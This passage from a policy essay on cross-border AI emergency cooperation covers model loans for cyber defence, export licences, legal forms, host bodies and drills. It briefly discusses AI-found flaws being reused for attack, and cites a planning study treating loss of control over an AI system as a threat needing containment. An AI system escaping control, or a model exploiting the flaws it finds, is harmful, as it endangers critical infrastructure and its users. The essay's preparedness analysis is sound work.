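| 5:00 | The model lists 30 possible flaws, and the analysts find two that match the attackers' traces |
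| 9:00 | The provider's engineers reject the model's first patch because it closes only one of the two flaws |
| 13:00 | A second patch passes tests on a copy of the pump controls |
| 15:00 | The water company installs it at one pumping station |
| 24:00 | The other stations follow, and the software's maker receives a confidential report |
| 75:00 | Access ends automatically, and the provider deletes the company's code but keeps the log of commands |

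The times are guesses, although the Charter's staff do complete their first steps in about two hours. Preparing the licence in advance saves the most time. An ordinary export licence can take weeks, but here officials did the slow part, checking the response team and its security, long before the attack. When the request arrives, they only have to decide whether anything about it is unusual. The loan goes ahead unless they object, so it isn't held up if an official can't be reached.

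If an order like that of 12 June arrives at hour 6, the analysts lose access after identifying two flaws but before repairing either. If the order bars only foreigners from using the model and doesn't forbid sharing results, the provider's American staff can finish the patch and send it. The licence should permit that sharing in advance. It could also promise the borrower a written reason for any cutoff and, unless the borrower is misusing the model, a few hours' notice. Governments will insist on keeping the power to stop a loan at once, and the licence's wording is unlikely to change that.

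The shut-off at hour 75 ends only access to the model. The water company keeps its patch, and the analysts keep what they learned about the pump software. If the attackers return, the team can request an extension with one phone call and a new set of logs. If the patch had flooded a street, the liability terms agreed beforehand would have determined who paid.

### Lost advantage

Countries with leading AI companies may not want to give up their lead. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it wrote that the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A rival that borrows a model learns how good it is, and could use thousands of its answers to train another model. Intelligence agencies also worry, less publicly, that they can no longer use a software flaw once a foreign government repairs it.

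A 72-hour loan gives away little of this. The weights stay with the provider, which can limit the number of questions and notice when a borrower asks about things unrelated to the attack. The lead may also be short, since in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. The flaws that agencies want to keep secret are usually also present in American hospitals and power stations, which run much of the same software. Keeping a flaw secret is safe only if no enemy has found it, and AI has made that much less likely.

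### Use for attack

The worry about attacks is harder to answer. A flaw found for defence can also be used for attack, so a borrower can benefit without visibly misusing the model. The pump software in the example probably runs in other countries too. Four analysts now know how to break into those systems, and they knew 19 hours before the software's maker did.

Limiting the search to the borrower's own code doesn't solve this, because most software contains components that are also used around the world. For example, any government can truthfully say that it owns servers running Linux, as most of the world's servers do. Mythos Preview linked several flaws in the core of Linux into a way to take complete control of a machine.

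The provider can reduce the risk by telling the software's maker about each flaw as soon as the analysts confirm it, which in the example would have been at hour 5 instead of hour 24. It can also withhold working attack code, since defenders seldom need it to write a patch. If a borrower's intentions are in real doubt, the provider's own experts should run the model and send only the patch, which reveals no more than any patch published by a software company.

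### Dependence on a few companies and their governments

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A country that plans its defence around a borrowed model may train fewer people of its own, and the provider's government can threaten to cut off its access. Bove describes the possibility that Washington could turn Anthropic's models off again as a risk to the company's plans to sell shares, and foreign borrowers face the same risk.

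A second provider adds little protection if it is also American, because one decision in Washington could stop both companies. OpenAI has a programme similar to Glasswing, called Daybreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In the same fortnight that Mythos was unavailable, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave the authorities details of the partners who could use it.

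A model with public weights is a better reserve, because no government can switch off a copy that already runs on a country's own machines. It will be weaker, though perhaps by less than people assume. When Anthropic tried to reproduce Fable 5's results from Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that found the same flaws. Those flaws were simple, so the test shows only that a weaker model can handle routine work.

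The risk of losing a borrowed model later doesn't justify refusing it during an attack, because refusing leaves the country worse off immediately. Before an attack, response teams should practise with models they could run themselves and base their emergency plans on those, so that a borrowed model speeds up their work but losing it doesn't leave them helpless. They should also ask for fixes before access to a model, because the lending country can't recall a patch that a water company has already installed.

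## Legal form, host body and rehearsal

The loan to the water company would work only because governments had agreed its terms beforehand and an operator answered the call. No such agreement or operator exists for AI emergencies. Governments would have to choose a legal form, find a body to run the arrangement and make sure the people on duty have practised using it.

### Three legal forms

The International Charter is an agreement between agencies, so no parliament had to ratify it. Under its founding text, two signatures were enough to bring it into force. It runs for five years at a time and renews automatically. A member can leave after giving 180 days' written notice and should try to keep contributing during that period. The Board can authorize any organization to ask for help, which is probably why the members could open the Charter to disaster agencies worldwide in 2012 without rewriting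 it.

An AI version could start just as simply. Two national cyber response teams could sign a short agreement this winter, begin exchanging warnings and let others join later. But an agency can promise only what it controls. A response team can answer the phone at night, but it can't grant an export licence, pay for damage done by a foreign company's patch or stop a regulator from punishing a company that reported early. A notice period also does little to help when a government can overrule its own agency within hours.

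A treaty binds the state, so it could cover all of those promises. But treaties are slow, and some governments opt out of the expensive parts. The Tampere Convention on emergency telecommunications took more than six years to come into force, and 24 countries have rejected the nuclear assistance treaty's indemnity. AI companies can't join a treaty, so each government would still need a law or a contract to bind its own developers.

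Chatham House, a British policy institute, proposed another approach in March 2026, in which governments would draft agreements now for adoption once a crisis creates the political will. For these "off-the-shelf" agreements to work, each draft would have to specify the main obligations and how to carry them out. It would be divided into modules so that governments could pick the ones that fit the crisis, such as those for a particular industry. Existing bodies would have to be ready to monitor or enforce the agreement, because new ones take time to set up.

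| | Agreement between agencies | Binding treaty | Ready-drafted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the commitment | The agencies that sign | States | Nobody, until governments adopt it |
| Time to start | Weeks or months | Usually years | Unknown, since it depends on a crisis |
| What it can cover | Warnings, contact points, exercises | Also licences, indemnities and shared safe harbours | Either |
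| Main weakness | A government can overrule its agency | Ratification is slow and states opt out | It does nothing before adoption |

### Waiting for a crisis

The case for drafting agreements in advance starts from a deadlock between the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its AI companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights to outsiders. A crisis could change both positions, because doing nothing would become more harmful, leaders would have less time, and governments that usually block agreements would find it harder to do so.

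Wilkinson and colleagues argue that some kind of rules will follow a crisis and that whoever has prepared will shape them, but they do not claim that crises reliably produce good rules. Their precedents are the Chernobyl accident, which led to international nuclear safety rules; the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new banking rules; and WannaCry, the malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017, after which governments strengthened their national cyber authorities.

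Chernobyl best supports the case for agreeing protocols in advance. Governments adopted the conventions on nuclear accident notification and assistance five months after the explosion, and the notification convention took effect a month later. They moved that fast partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects. But the reactor fire had been out since May, so the treaties could help only with later accidents.

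An AI emergency may be over before any group of governments could adopt even a fully drafted agreement. In October's PHP leak, the fix was public less than a day after the first catalogue numbers appeared online.

Covid-19 lasted long enough for governments to write new rules during the emergency, but they failed to. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement more than five years after the outbreak began, and it is not yet in force. The pandemic, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat as a cautionary tale, also counts against their argument, because a crisis can make governments less willing to share. In 2020 many governments restricted exports of masks and medicines. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were also an emergency measure.

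Chatham House argues that governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment of 2016 faster because an American-led draft had been ready for years. The amendment commits them to phasing down HFCs, a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The draft may have sped up agreement, but no sudden crisis prompted the amendment, and it took effect only in January 2019. It also changed a treaty that every country had already joined, and AI has no such treaty to amend.

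Chatham House proposes leaving enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty to a later stage of approval, which would make drafting easier. But governments find these questions the hardest, and they might then have to settle them at the height of a crisis. The Pandemic Agreement shows the risk of postponing difficult questions, since it is now held up by the annex that negotiators put off.

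The events of 2026 are a mild test of the theory. In the months after the Hugging Face breach, the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents, Singapore proposed a reporting pilot and Australia promised a law. The breaches may not explain all three, but moderate crises seem to lead to national rules and small agreements sooner than to a general agreement.

Chatham House's more practical suggestion is for existing institutions to write their own emergency procedures, because they could use them without waiting for states to agree. Agencies could therefore start exchanging warnings now under a short voluntary agreement. Meanwhile, lawyers could draft the indemnity and the export licence, which only governments can approve, so that both are ready for the months after the next serious incident. Countries that want to move faster could sign those drafts in pairs. For example,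 an agreement between the United States and Japan would be enough to cover a Japanese hospital that needed an American model.

### Finding a host

Somebody has to keep the list of contact points up to date, run the message system and notice when an office stops answering.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) could offer the widest membership, and Chatham House suggests that ODET develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. But ODET is a policy office, so it would have to hire engineers and staff a desk day and night. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, and the UN generally can't override governments on technology. A smaller job would suit ODET better, such as passing on requests for help, as UN bodies do for the Charter.

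For shocks to the financial system, Chatham House proposes the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mostly from the G20 countries. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, and it has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis. In 2025 it published a common format for financial firms to report operational failures and cyberattacks. Central bankers would be the right people to contact if AI trading systems started a panic, but they would be little help with stolen model weights or a hospital's network. The FSB therefore makes more sense as a specialist branch than as the general host.

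The international network of AI security institutes has more of the right expertise. Chatham House considers it the most promising home for rapid-response teams, since its members already test models together and some have agreements with the leading developers. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work well. Members ran a joint test of AI agents in July 2025 and published points of agreement on automated testing in February 2026, but neither task requires staff to be on call around the clock.

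The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of expert discussions at the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, proposes extending the network's work to common standards for incident reports and shared procedures for response. It also notes that the institutes lack enforcement powers, and that companies might stop giving them voluntary early access to models if they gained such powers. The lack of enforcement powers matters less for a host, which has to pass on warnings but doesn't have to punish anyone. Membership is a bigger problem, because neither China nor Russia was among the network's founders in 2024. The network could therefore run a response team for allies but would struggle to host a system for everyone.

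China has promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Governments signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to create it, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The United States seems unlikely to join, so an arrangement hosted there would have the same problem in reverse.

The Charter avoids this choice because its members take turns leading it for six months each, so they don't have to agree on where to put a headquarters and no member controls it for long. The lead agency coordinates operations, administration and relations with outsiders, and hosts the Board's meeting at the start of its term. India's agency handed over to France's CNES on 8 October 2025, which was to hand over to ESA and the United Arab Emirates' agency jointly in April 2026, according to the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters' *CNES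 leads the International Charter*.

The lead agency has a lot of work to do. CNES appointed a larger team for its term. In 2024 the German and Brazilian agencies led for much of the year and found the project managers for 40 per cent of the activations. Rotation also depends on ESA running the same web platform whichever agency leads.

Rotating the lead of an AI arrangement could also discourage reporting, because American companies would hesitate to send reports on their models' failures to an office in Beijing, as would Chinese companies to one in Washington. The lead could therefore chair meetings and organize exercises while a small permanent desk ran the message system. The contact points would encrypt their messages to one another so that neither the lead nor the desk could read them unless the sender asked for help. Singapore would be a plausible place for the desk, given its interest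 in a reporting pilot. If the two blocs built separate systems anyway, they should at least connect their desks.

### Rivals in the same arrangement

American, Chinese and Russian agencies already work together in the International Charter. In 2024 members activated it four times for disasters in Russia (two floods, a wildfire and an oil spill) and once for a hurricane in the United States. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, provided four project managers and helped write the Charter's annual report with the French and German agencies and two European ones.

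Other space cooperation with Russia has suffered more than the Charter. War on the Rocks notes that joint projects continued almost without interruption after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but that this began to change when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Russia's war on Ukraine has caused lasting damage to international spaceflight cooperation* reports that Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, threatened to end cooperation on the International Space Station over sanctions. ESA broke off a joint mission to put a rover on Mars. Two years later, Russian officers were still taking weekly turns on call for the Charter.

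One reason may be that the Charter's founding text has no procedure for expelling a member. It covers only voluntary withdrawal and ending the Charter by mutual consent, so no one could demand an expulsion vote in 2022. An AI arrangement would need some way to suspend members who leak or misuse warnings. Like the Charter, it could still keep unrelated disputes from cutting off communication, by allowing suspension only for breaking its own rules.

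Membership doesn't guarantee a useful contribution. In 2024 the Charter Mapper could process only 48 per cent of the images from Russia's Kanopus-V satellites, mainly because some files lacked required data or had blank spaces in their folder names. A rival might similarly join an AI arrangement and send reports that nobody could use, through carelessness or on purpose.

One objection to using the Charter as a model is that whoever provides AI help may lose an advantage, whereas a Charter member gives up almost nothing by sharing an image of a flood. The member keeps its satellite, decides which images to release and can leave out its military satellites.

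This objection is stronger for loans, which show a rival what a model can do, than for warnings. If an American developer warns a Chinese power company that an AI agent has entered the company's network, the United States loses very little. It also has good reason to want the warning sent before anyone mistakes the intrusion for an attack. The developer risks embarrassment and lawsuits, but it runs the same risks when it warns an ally.

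The deadlock that Wilkinson and colleagues describe is also less of an obstacle here. China objects to inspectors who could see its companies' models, and the United States objects to limits on what its companies may build. A warning arrangement needs neither inspectors nor limits, just as the Charter works without anyone inspecting a satellite. Rivals will therefore probably join a system for warnings and fixes if it requires nothing more, but they will rarely lend each other models. Governments should avoid combining this system with model loans, because the dispute over loans could then block the warnings.

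### How prepared governments are

The World Internet Conference, an organization based in Beijing, produced the broadest survey of readiness. Its working group included experts from Cambridge and several other foreign institutions. The survey assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table shows the share of countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for the tasks that matter most in an emergency.

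| Task | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | More than half |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |

So at most seven of the 24 countries can reliably warn other countries and practise with them, although most attend the meetings. The real number may be somewhat higher, because confidential arrangements don't appear in public documents. The share of all countries that can do both may be lower than in this group, since 13 of the 24 are rich and only three come from the World Bank's two lowest income groups.

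The Athens Roundtable, a closed-door meeting in London of 36 experts from 12 countries, reached a similar view, though it didn't measure anything. According to The Future Society's summary, the capacity to respond to AI incidents "exists on paper only". Many organizations have never tested their plans, and their staff may have had no training, or had it so long ago that they have forgotten it or AI has made it obsolete. Airlines and nuclear plants, by contrast, have to hold exercises. These opinions had notable support among the participants, but the summary doesn't present them as a consensus. Nine months later, OpenAI's warning to Australia sat unread for almost 36 hours, which is the sort of failure the experts had in mind.

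In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) at Oxford and the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce asked which capabilities a government should build when it can't predict the crisis. They looked at four kinds of threat: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios.

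They then paired government capabilities with scenarios and asked, for each pair, whether the capability applied, whether a government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Under their "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Its rank depends on the share of scenarios in which it passes.

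Joint action with other countries and mobilizing a government's own institutions both ranked near the top under this rule and most of the others. Under a rule that counts only capabilities able to stop the crisis, containing an AI system already in use passed in 32 per cent of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilizing institutions passed in 4 per cent. Cooperation seems to help in almost any crisis, but it usually has to be combined with shutting something down.

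The pilot also suggests that a response can be fragile. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute. If each of the 12 had an independent 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be only 54 per cent (0.95^12).

The ranking is thin evidence, however. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They say they consider the ranking tentative. The method is more dependable, and a government could repeat it with its own experts.

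China has gone further than most countries in fitting AI into its ordinary emergency planning. Its emergency law divides the work into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and rebuilding. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues report that guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to companies that offer generative AI, and set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

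A Chinese contact point could therefore draw on a national system and on officials who already sort incidents by severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that much of the technical detail is still missing and that China's AI rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. The framework is also domestic, so China would still have to decide when to warn other governments.

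### Training and exercises

The Charter trains people separately for each job. In March and April 2024, ESA taught 23 current and future authorized users online how and when to request help. Project managers and map-makers learn to use the Charter's software, often in sessions held alongside Board meetings, as in Strasbourg in October 2025. By April 2026, the members had set up a training subgroup, according to the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters' *International Charter Newsletter* (2026).

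The most useful model for AI is the International Charter's refresher exercise for emergency on-call officers, who order the satellite images. Some of them rarely handle a real disaster. ESA's officers, for instance, took only four calls in 2024. So twice a year all the officers take part in an exercise that runs over several weeks or months. The two in 2024 had 28 and 26 participants. The Charter's annual report gives the attendance but not the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the officers made mistakes or got faster.

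An AI arrangement would need more practice than this. The Charter's staff also learn from frequent real activations, while serious AI emergencies should be much rarer. AI models change so quickly that a drill held in spring could be out of date by autumn.

Countries with a difficult relationship can prepare together too. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) recalls helping to draw up a procedure for Israel and Jordan, which lie on either side of the same earthquake fault, to coordinate their use of social media in a shared disaster. Experts wrote it in 2015 through a structured consensus process. No major earthquake has tested it since, so although it shows that experts from such neighbours can agree on a text, it doesn't show that their governments would follow it.

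For AI, the easiest exercise to run is an unannounced test message. Once a month, the desk could send one to every contact point at a random hour and time the reply. The lead agency would phone any government that missed two in a row. These tests would have exposed a weakness like Services Australia's unattended inbox long before OpenAI wrote to it.

Twice a year, members could rehearse a whole incident with the companies taking part. In the scenario, a developer might report strange traffic leaving its servers, correct the report six hours later and then ask three countries to search their networks. The organizers should include planned problems, such as two governments sending contradictory requests or the official who approves export licences being on a plane. WHO ran a multinational exercise, Polaris II, in April 2026 to test how information and staff move between countries in an outbreak,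 and the World Internet Conference recommends that AI planners learn from such drills.

At least once a year, a response team should also borrow a real model under the emergency licence and use it to repair a copy of a real system, because lawyers and export officials tend to find problems only when they handle an actual request. Members should publish how long each step took, as the Charter does with its delivery times, but keep confidential which country's systems failed and how. A government might refuse to take part if attackers could learn its weaknesses from a bad result.
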